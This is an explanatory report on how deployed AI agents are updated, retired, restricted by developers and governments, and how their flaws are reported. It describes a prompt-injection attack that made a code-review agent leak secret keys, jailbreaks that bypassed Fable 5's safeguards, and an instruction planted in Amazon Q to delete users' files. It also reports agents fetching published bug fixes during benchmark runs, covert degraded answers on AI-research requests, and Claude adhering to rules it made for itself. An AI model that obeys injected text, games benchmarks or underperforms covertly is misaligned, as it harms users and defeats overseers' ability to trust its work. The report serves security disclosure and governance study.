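# Governance of upgrades, bug fixes and self-improvement in deployed AI agents

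## What changes when a deployed agent is updated

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Businesses use agents to answer customers, search for information and write software. The developer of an agent is the company or project that builds the agent or its underlying model (EU law says "provider" for AI systems and "manufacturer" for products). The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own business. Both keep changing an agent after it enters use, and some agents also change themselves. Governing those changes means deciding who may make them, what checks to run first, how to undo a bad change and who is responsible for the harm it does.

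Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job without the newer model that the word "update" suggests. It can also get worse without one.

### The parts of an agent

An agent runs on a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Users notice new weights more than any other change, but the size of the gain varies. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each agent 52 times on each model. The score measured how often the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. A larger model from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091. With one agent, pi, the gain was 0.0152, more than twice what the other two got.

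The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user message, and a few lines of it can greatly affect the model's behaviour. On July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released an update that gave outdated instructions to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI traced the behaviour to those lines, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

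Persistent memory is the set of notes an agent keeps from one session and reads in later ones. A skill is a stored procedure, in text or code, that an agent can load and reuse. Either can be edited without any training, and the edit can help or hurt. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, tested seven methods by which agents revise their prompts, skills and memories, and found both helpful and harmful versions among the candidates. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models rewrite skills written by human experts, with no feedback on the results. After thirty rounds, agents using the rewritten skills scored an average of 15 points lower on SkillsBench, a standard set of test tasks.

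Tools are the actions an agent can take. In one release, the developers of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, rewrote its search tools and changed how tool output was returned to the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the model held fixed, the agent then used 52% more tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge) but still solved 26% of its test tasks.

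Permissions limit what the tools may access. Liu and Han (2026) discovered their effect by accident in *What Does a Harness Buy?* In early runs of their experiment, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent fetched the published fix for the bug from the code-sharing site GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Settings, such as how long the model reasons before it acts, trade quality against time and cost.

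An agent also has a harness, the software that gives the model context, runs its tools and sets its limits. Small details of the harness can affect how a run ends. The harness PI sets no default time limit on a command, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, counted 34 runs that were blocked by a final command that never returned. OpenHands, another harness, ends a run after repeated identical failures. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 kept repeating an edit command with the content missing. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero.

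### One model name, different systems

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper from November 2026, writes an agent's whole configuration as a list of six entries, or tuple:

*I* = (*M*, *P*, *Mem*, *T*, *C*, *G*)

Here *M* is the model, *P* is the prompt and policy configuration, *Mem* is the persistent memory (Lonkar writes it as a script M), *T* is the tools, and *C* is the orchestration logic, the code that orders the steps, retries and stops. *G* is the governance constraints (tool permissions, data access limits, resource ceilings and required human approvals). An update replaces one or more entries. Skills and reasoning settings have no separate letter; skills fit under *T* or *Mem*, and a reasoning setting fits best under *C*.

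*MedicalHarness* (2026) uses a shorter notation that describes an agent as a pair, a model and a harness. The harness consists of three procedures, which select what the model receives, carry out its actions and end the run. The pair is enough for comparing test scores, but the six entries are more useful for governance because different people often control different entries.

A model's name does not identify an agent, because the model is only one entry in the tuple. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 63 hard command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. It solved 36 of them inside OpenHands and 19 inside PI. The model *M* was the same both times, but the instructions, tools and control loop around it differed. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands. The effect of changing one entry therefore depends on the others. Replacing Claude with GPT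 would lose a team five tasks in OpenHands but gain it 19 in PI.

It is less clear how large such effects usually are. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses on software repairs. They also reran the same combinations with nothing changed, which most comparisons don't do. On their hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a plain rerun. No harness led across all the models, and large gaps appeared only in particular pairings. The harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another. Li and colleagues scored each pairing once, on a different set of tasks, so GPT's seven extra tasks under PI may be luck, but Claude's loss of seventeen is harder to explain that way. Both studies suggest that a result obtained with one model and harness does not carry over to another pairing.

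### Kinds of change, and who makes them

An upgrade replaces a part with a version that its maker intends to be better. Anthropic's upgrade from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026 changed more than *M*, because the new model came with a revised system prompt (Willison, 2026). A bug fix restores the behaviour that the developer intended, as when xAI removed the outdated instructions from Grok. A security patch closes a gap that an attacker could use. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes a system named ADR with a check that stops recognisable passwords and keys from leaking through prompts. Adding that check to an agent with such a leak would be a security patch.

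A change of default alters what users get unless they choose otherwise. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent Claude Code from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A retirement withdraws a part or a whole version. For example, OpenAI withdrew "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select, in March 2026. Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own memory, instructions, skills, code or weights, such as the skill rewriting in Chen's experiment.

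These labels describe the purpose of a change, and a single release can fit several of them. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies changes by their legal effect instead. A "substantial modification" is an unplanned change that affects a system's legal compliance, or any change to the system's intended purpose. A small edit to a prompt could qualify if it gave the agent a new purpose.

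Changes also come from different sources. Developers supply most new models and harness releases. The five open-source coding agents that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Most agents of this type update automatically or urge the user to accept the new version. When quality drops after an update, users tend to blame the model, even when only the harness has changed.

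The deployer makes more local changes, to its own instructions, the tools it connects and the permissions it grants. Ge and colleagues describe how Nubank manages customer-support agents by giving each component of the prompt a version number and each model a separate performance baseline before a migration. The third source of change is the agent itself, when it writes to its own memory or skills as it works. In Lonkar's scheme, all three kinds of change have the same formal structure. A process, which may be a search program, a language model or a group of people, takes the current configuration and the experience so far and produces a candidate for the next configuration.

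Changes from different sources can conflict. A deployer may spend months tuning its instructions to one model's behavior, and then the developer replaces that model. Version pinning, which means staying on a named version instead of receiving updates automatically, gives some protection, but less when the model runs on someone else's servers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka pinned their agents' versions and model names, but the hosting services chose which build of a model to serve, and the researchers had no record of the choice. The model can therefore change while the name in the *M* entry stays the same.

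### Where ordinary software practice stops fitting

Agent developers borrow routines that software teams use for risky releases. In a shadow run, a new version works on real inputs without its outputs taking effect. A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users or tasks before the rest. Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a change has gone wrong. All three routines address regressions, which are losses of quality or safety caused by a change.

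A team can usually expect a conventional program to give the same result each time it runs on the same input, but can rarely expect this of an agent. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but does not remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at software repairs and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run they picked. The scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words.

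That undermines the ordinary unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the output with a fixed answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) calls such tests "flaky by design" for agents whose behaviour varies. The variation also makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. In the flight-delay experiment, the larger model was clearly better on average, but a team that tried each model once would have seen the smaller one do better 28% of the time. Telling the agents themselves apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

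Lonkar proposes using non-inferiority tests to decide whether to release an update. These statistical tests check that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Every capability that the update must not damage would have its own test, with the margin fixed before anyone looks at the results. Lonkar supports the proposal with a mathematical argument and a simulation, but no trial on a working agent.

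Programmers can often trace a crash to a line of code, but the cause of an agent's fault can be harder to find. According to Ge and colleagues, users complained that Claude Research, Anthropic's search agent, missed information that was easy to find, and its team could not tell whether the queries, the choice of sources or a failing tool was to blame. The team had to add detailed records of each run before it could locate the failures. Even in the Grok case, where the causes were lines of text, xAI had to find them by removing instructions and watching what changed.

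OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that came from training rather than from particular lines of code. Its models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. At first, no single change stood out as the cause. But the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which led researchers to a training reward meant to encourage a playful style. The reward happened to give higher scores to answers with creatures in them. OpenAI had applied it only to the "Nerdy" personality, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality.

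Repairs are risky because changing one behaviour can affect another. A fix in conventional software can also break something elsewhere, but programmers can look for the connection in the code, whereas no code they can inspect links a reward for playfulness to the wording of an unrelated answer. Prompts can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, an instruction that Anthropic added to make Claude Code less wordy contributed to worse coding. A repair also may not reach the next version. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the researchers found the cause, and the mentions of goblins returned. OpenAI then added an instruction against them to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. In the tuple's notation, this was a temporary repair in *P* for a fault in *M*.

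Rolling back an update undoes less for an agent than for a word processor. Lonkar notes that rollback restores the configuration but cannot reverse the agent's external actions, such as a payment sent to the wrong account. An update may also arrive while an agent is halfway through a long task. The Claude Research team handled this by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one, so that tasks already under way could finish on the version that started them.

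## Who decides which changes an agent receives

Whoever runs the model has the most say over how an agent changes. When an agent is hosted, meaning its model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can replace the model, rewrite its system prompt or switch it off without asking the businesses and people who use it. They can object, put off the change or leave, but the developer usually decides how long they can put it off. The table below covers hosted agents and reflects practice in the United States in 2026. European law adds a check by requiring a new assessment for a substantial modification to a high-risk system.

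| Decision | Developer | Deployer | User | Government | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | New models, prompts and harness releases | Its own instructions, tools and permissions | Requests and complaints | A repair or a withdrawal | Edits to its own memory and skills |
| Approve it | Its own releases | Its own local changes | Only where the product asks before updating | Informally, or through export controls | Only edits that its permissions allow |
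| Refuse it | Yes | By pinning a version until it retires, or by changing supplier | By leaving | Yes, by order | No |
| Delay it | Yes | Until the retirement date | Only while the product offers the old version | Yes, by order or request | No |
| Reverse it | Yes | Its own changes, and a change of model while the old one is available | Its own settings | Its own orders | Its own edits, if its permissions allow |
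| Be told of it | Makes most changes itself | Notice of retirements, less often of smaller changes | Differs by product | Before release, if the developer agrees | At Anthropic, an interview before retirement |

### Hosted, pinned and downloaded models

A developer can change a hosted model for every customer at once. On July 12, 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced changes that would make GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, use less of each customer's allowance. His announcement, reproduced by Willison (2026), described the exact impact as still "to be quantified and shared". On July 29, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gave a general account of the efficiency work, covering both the models and the way OpenAI runs them.

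Large customers can sometimes delay switching to a new model. OpenAI moves its Enterprise and Edu workspaces to the newest models automatically. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, customers whose work depends on an earlier model can turn some of the old ones back on for a limited transition period.

Pinning, or requesting an exact version of a model, gives a deployer more control. A deployer that uses a model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, can pin a version such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101 and test a newer one before switching. But pinning fixes only the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 21, 2026 version of the company's API rejects any request that sets a temperature, so a program that adopts that version must drop the setting even if its model stays the same.

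The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run their own copy, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains. Whoever deploys a copy makes nearly every decision in the table. The agent changes only when the deployer changes it, and the developer cannot set a date for retiring it. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot install it on other people's machines or recall the faulty copies. This lets a hospital keep a version it has tested thoroughly, but it also lets a criminal keep a version whose safeguards they have learned to bypass.

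### How long a pinned version lasts

A pin on a hosted model expires when the developer retires that version. Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The five notices it gave in 2026 were 60 to 62 days long, compared with 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. Anthropic also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, such as November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2.

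OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those tuned for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it. GPT-5 got the full six months, but on October 14, 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027, only three months later. Its shutdown schedule lists no safety or compliance reason. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that this shutdown comes "without required notice".

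The company that sells access to a model can have as much say over its retirement as the company that made it. Microsoft closes models on its Azure cloud service to new customers 12 months after launch and sets their retirement date at 18 months. It can also order an emergency retirement over a security problem. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host, so a model's retirement date can depend on where a customer buys it.

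These dates affect businesses that may have given little thought to which model version they use. Make, a platform for building automated workflows, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Customising a model does not prevent this, since OpenAI shuts down the versions that customers have trained further along with the underlying model. In some cases a customer can arrange dedicated capacity to keep a model running past its shutdown. OpenAI also retires the tools around its models. It set November 30, 2026 as the end date for Agent Builder, which customers used to assemble agents, and for the evaluation service they could use to test a replacement.

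Sixty days is a short time for a business with many agents to test a replacement. The harness experiments described earlier suggest that a recommended replacement may do worse inside a particular deployer's software. The deployer therefore has to test each agent separately by a deadline the developer sets, and telling two versions apart can take dozens of runs.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

People who use a chatbot through its website have weaker rights than API customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them needed more time to move their work and preferred the older model's style. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, this time with 15 days' notice, because few people used it. The Decoder's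 *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still picked the model on a given day, though that is hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Users organised within days. PiunikaWeb (2026) found them planning demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities for several dates in February. The #keep4o campaign accused OpenAI of breaking public promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give the "plenty of notice" it had offered. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the campaign called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". About 1,200 people signed a smaller petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, for a permanent "Classic Mode". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building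 DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others who tried to rebuild the model's personality themselves.

The protests of August 2025 delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT by about six months, but gave users no lasting right to the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave Business, Enterprise and Edu customers until April 3 to use GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers. Programmers could still use it through the API for most of another year.

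Anthropic acknowledges similar drawbacks when it retires its own models. It says it needs the capacity for new releases, but that users lose models they value, researchers can no longer repeat earlier comparisons, and retirement poses risks to safety and to the models' welfare. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, but has given no date.

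Anthropic also interviews models before they retire. Anthropic reports that in a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview procedure and published a support page on moving between models. So the model's answers influenced how Anthropic handles retirements, but the interview gave it no power to stop its own.

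### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Users can object when a model is retired because they can see that it is gone. They could not see some of the limits in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. When its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity or biology stopped a request, the user saw a notice and a less powerful model answered instead. Fable still answered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, but deliberately less well and without notifying the user.

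Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the developer's report on a model's safety testing. The card stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). The card named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In Lonkar's notation, Anthropic could alter *P* or *M* for selected requests while the user believed both were fixed.

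According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said the limits kept the model from speeding up the work of "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The percentage is a poor measure of the effect on people, because someone who builds AI models for a living could have met the limits many times a day.

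The backlash began within hours, and some of it came from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it supported the charge that AI companies use safety as cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that medical researchers who rely on AI would suffer too.

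Anthropic reversed the secrecy the next day and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In an explanation that Willison reproduced, it said that users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so a company needs time to make it robust. It added that a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, and that it had wanted to release Fable quickly with few false alarms. The restriction stayed, but flagged requests now visibly passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and programs using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the system. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

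The secrecy also undermined fault reporting. A user who gets a poor answer needs to know whether it comes from a bug, the model's limits or a deliberate restriction, because each calls for a different response. A researcher comparing models could also have mistaken a hidden restriction for a lack of ability.

The same complaint returned in November, when the programmer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude sabotaged machine-learning research "at every stage". Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. He attributed other complaints to Claude sticking too closely to rules it had made for itself during long tasks. A limit added in training applies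 to every user and triggers no notice, so users learn of it only if the developer tells them or they test for it.

### Government as decider

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government overruled the company and ordered it by letter to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The two models share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few cybersecurity partners. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Agents pinned to Fable 5 lost their model that evening, about a year before the earliest retirement date Anthropic now lists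 for it.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the findings as minor and already known, and objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

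Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. These results favour Anthropic's view of this method, though the government has not published the evidence behind its order. They also suggest that withdrawing a model achieves less when similar abilities are available in models that nobody can recall.

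Rozenshtein thought Commerce had most likely relied on its export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter without first consulting the public. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before. He called the authority plausible, but it is unclear whether remote use of a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. A control on the weights alone would have left ordinary users unaffected but shut out foreign staff at Anthropic, possibly including people needed for the repair.

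Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

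Meanwhile, an executive order of June 2 had told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the US government access to advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Roll Call, 2026). The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet on June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step and complained that such limits keep the best tools from users and cyber defenders. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the broad launch followed only after the administration approved it in July. The think tank argued that the treatment of Anthropic had made such requests hard to refuse.

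The government disputes that description. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing which organisations could use new models early, but a White House official told the broadcaster that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right because the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may also share them with foreign governments.

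A review before release could also miss much of what happens to an agent after deployment. Tech Policy Press points out that inexpensive training after the main training run can change a model's capabilities without crossing a threshold based on computing power, and recommends that any review look for such changes. New tools and permissions can also make an agent more dangerous, even if its model stays the same.

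### Changes that nobody approved

Rules about who may approve a change work only if the release system enforces them. Early on May 14, 2025, someone altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok on X, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

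Less than two months later, instructions in xAI's own release led Grok to praise Hitler. Preventing secret edits evidently does not ensure that approved changes are safe. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but usually only once it is in use.

An outsider can also tamper with an update. In July 2025 someone without authorization added an instruction to the source code of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the instruction in an official release, but said that an error had kept it from running. The company revoked the credentials involved, removed the code and issued a clean version. Users who delayed the update would have avoided the tampered release, but anyone who pinned that version would have kept it after the fix.

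### Central control or user choice

Speed is a strong argument for letting developers control updates. Once Anthropic finished its new classifier, it could apply the classifier to every Fable 5 user at once, without customers installing anything. Anthropic proposes to start deploying countermeasures against the worst attacks, such as one already disrupting power grids, as soon as it confirms their severity. Waiting for thousands of deployers to accept a patch would leave many of them exposed.

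Supporters of user choice can argue that a security fix does not always require a new model. The fix for Fable was in a separate classifier, so a customer could in principle keep a familiar model and still be protected. This works less well when the fault is in the model's weights. Even the separate classifier made Fable less useful for some harmless coding.

Supporting fewer versions saves a developer work, because it must test each new attack against every version it supports and keep the hardware to run them. But when a developer forces customers to upgrade, they have to check that their own prompts and tools still work, since the developer cannot test them all. A forced upgrade also puts every customer on the same version, so one mistake in it can affect them all.

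The first argument for user choice is that people come to rely on a model. They had built routines, creative projects and, in some cases, emotional attachments around GPT-4o, and they had two weeks to replace it. OpenAI can reply that a company should not have to run a little-used model forever. Some of the attachment was also to a fault, since GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery and OpenAI had already withdrawn one update that made it worse. These are reasonable grounds for retiring the model eventually, but they do not explain why businesses needed seven more weeks than individuals.

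Developers can less easily dismiss the issue of consent, because a user who does not know about a change cannot agree to it or look for an alternative. Anthropic's defence of secrecy in June had some merit, since visible refusals help people search for gaps. But the company gave up the advantage of secrecy within a day, and it had already accepted the same risk for cybersecurity and biology, where the possible harm was at least as serious.

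The right to leave a supplier is of little use without an alternative to move to. A deployer can protect itself by keeping its prompts, test cases and agent memory in a form that works with another supplier's model, or by running open weights. An individual who liked GPT-4o's manner could only try to get another model to imitate it.

Users have the weakest claim to refuse a change when other people bear the risk. Someone who keeps a flattering chatbot mainly endangers their own judgement, but someone who keeps a model with a known security hole may endanger strangers. OpenAI's notice policy allows for this by shortening the usual notice periods when safety requires it. Someone must still decide what counts as a safety problem, and in June the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about one report. Anthropic is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It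 would score a method of bypassing safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

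## How flaws are reported and how finders and fixers are rewarded

The US government acted on the Amazon researchers' report about Fable 5 within three days of the model's release. An independent researcher who finds a flaw usually has to work harder to get a response, and may have to promise to keep quiet about the flaw in return. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This covers both security holes that an attacker can exploit and harmful behaviour that needs no attacker, such as an agent deleting files its user wanted to keep.

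### From discovery to publication

The security researcher Aonan Guan found similar flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code Security Review, checks proposed changes to software on GitHub. Guan wrote commands into the title of a proposed change, and the agent followed them, posting secret keys in a public comment. This kind of attack, which hides instructions in text an agent reads as part of its task, is called prompt injection. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Guan reported the flaw in October 2025 through HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for developers.

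The developer then has to reproduce the flaw and triage it, which means deciding how urgent it is and who should handle it. Anthropic found that the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. In November it paid Guan $100 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first dismissed the flaw in its Copilot agent as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed sum.

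None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security scanners use to recognise a known flaw. A deployer that had pinned an affected version would therefore get no warning from its scanner. Publication matters more when deployers pin versions, because they must learn of a flaw before they can decide to update.

Reports often lack the details a developer needs to repair a flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, route of access and user's location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website or API, or through other companies' products. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Longer forms collect more but discourage people from reporting. The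 form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. Only two systems include a question about whether the finder has already published the flaw or soon will, although recipients said this affects which reports they handle first.

### Why harmful behaviour is harder to handle

Agents can behave differently from run to run, so their flaws are harder to confirm than ordinary security holes. In its bounty programme for safety flaws, OpenAI (2026) accepts a prompt injection against an agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. Reviewers can check this threshold, but it excludes attacks that are dangerous when repeated. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). The success rate is also hard to measure. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of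 succeeding at least five times in ten attempts, and so appearing to qualify.

A low failure rate can have two causes that call for different repairs. Suppose an agent does harm in one session in 100,000. A rare input may trigger the fault every time, so a user who saved that input can give the developer a reliable test. Or the fault may depend on the random sampling of the model's words, and a tester would then need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

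Another difficulty is that developers commonly use private criteria to grade the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that one developer may give its top rating to a jailbreak that another pays little attention to. Anthropic has acknowledged that no agreed scale exists. Its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

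A jailbreak rates zero on this scale if it adds nothing to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious hole in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the hole before anyone else could have done so would have rated as severe, but it would rate zero now because every scanner detects the hole. The scale is useful for deciding how fast to respond to an attack, but it does not cover an agent that deletes files by mistake.

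The same flaw may also exist in several companies' models, since developers use similar training data and designs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks work on a wide range of harmful requests. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a finder may need to warn a dozen organisations, and that filling in their forms can take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so a finder who tells only one company may leave the others exposed.

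Sometimes the evidence of a flaw is illegal. For example, a researcher may commit an offence by keeping or sending sexual images of children that an image generator produced. Few of the 12 reporting systems explain what to do in that case.

### The 2025 proposal and what followed

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposes borrowing practices from software security. Under the plan, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), finders would use a standard flaw report and follow rules of good faith, such as protecting privacy and not harming users. Developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and not to ban their accounts. Many developers' terms of use discourage outsiders from probing their models.

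The researchers also wanted a shared coordination centre to pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of flaws and repairs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags could direct reports to the right recipients. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to those about cybersecurity. Conventional software has had a similar centre, CERT/CC, since 1988.

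Legal protection for finders has advanced furthest, at least in written policies. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt. It builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reported. In its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but reserves the right to judge what counts as good faith. It also lets finders report similar flaws to other companies, but asks them not to publish until it gives written permission.

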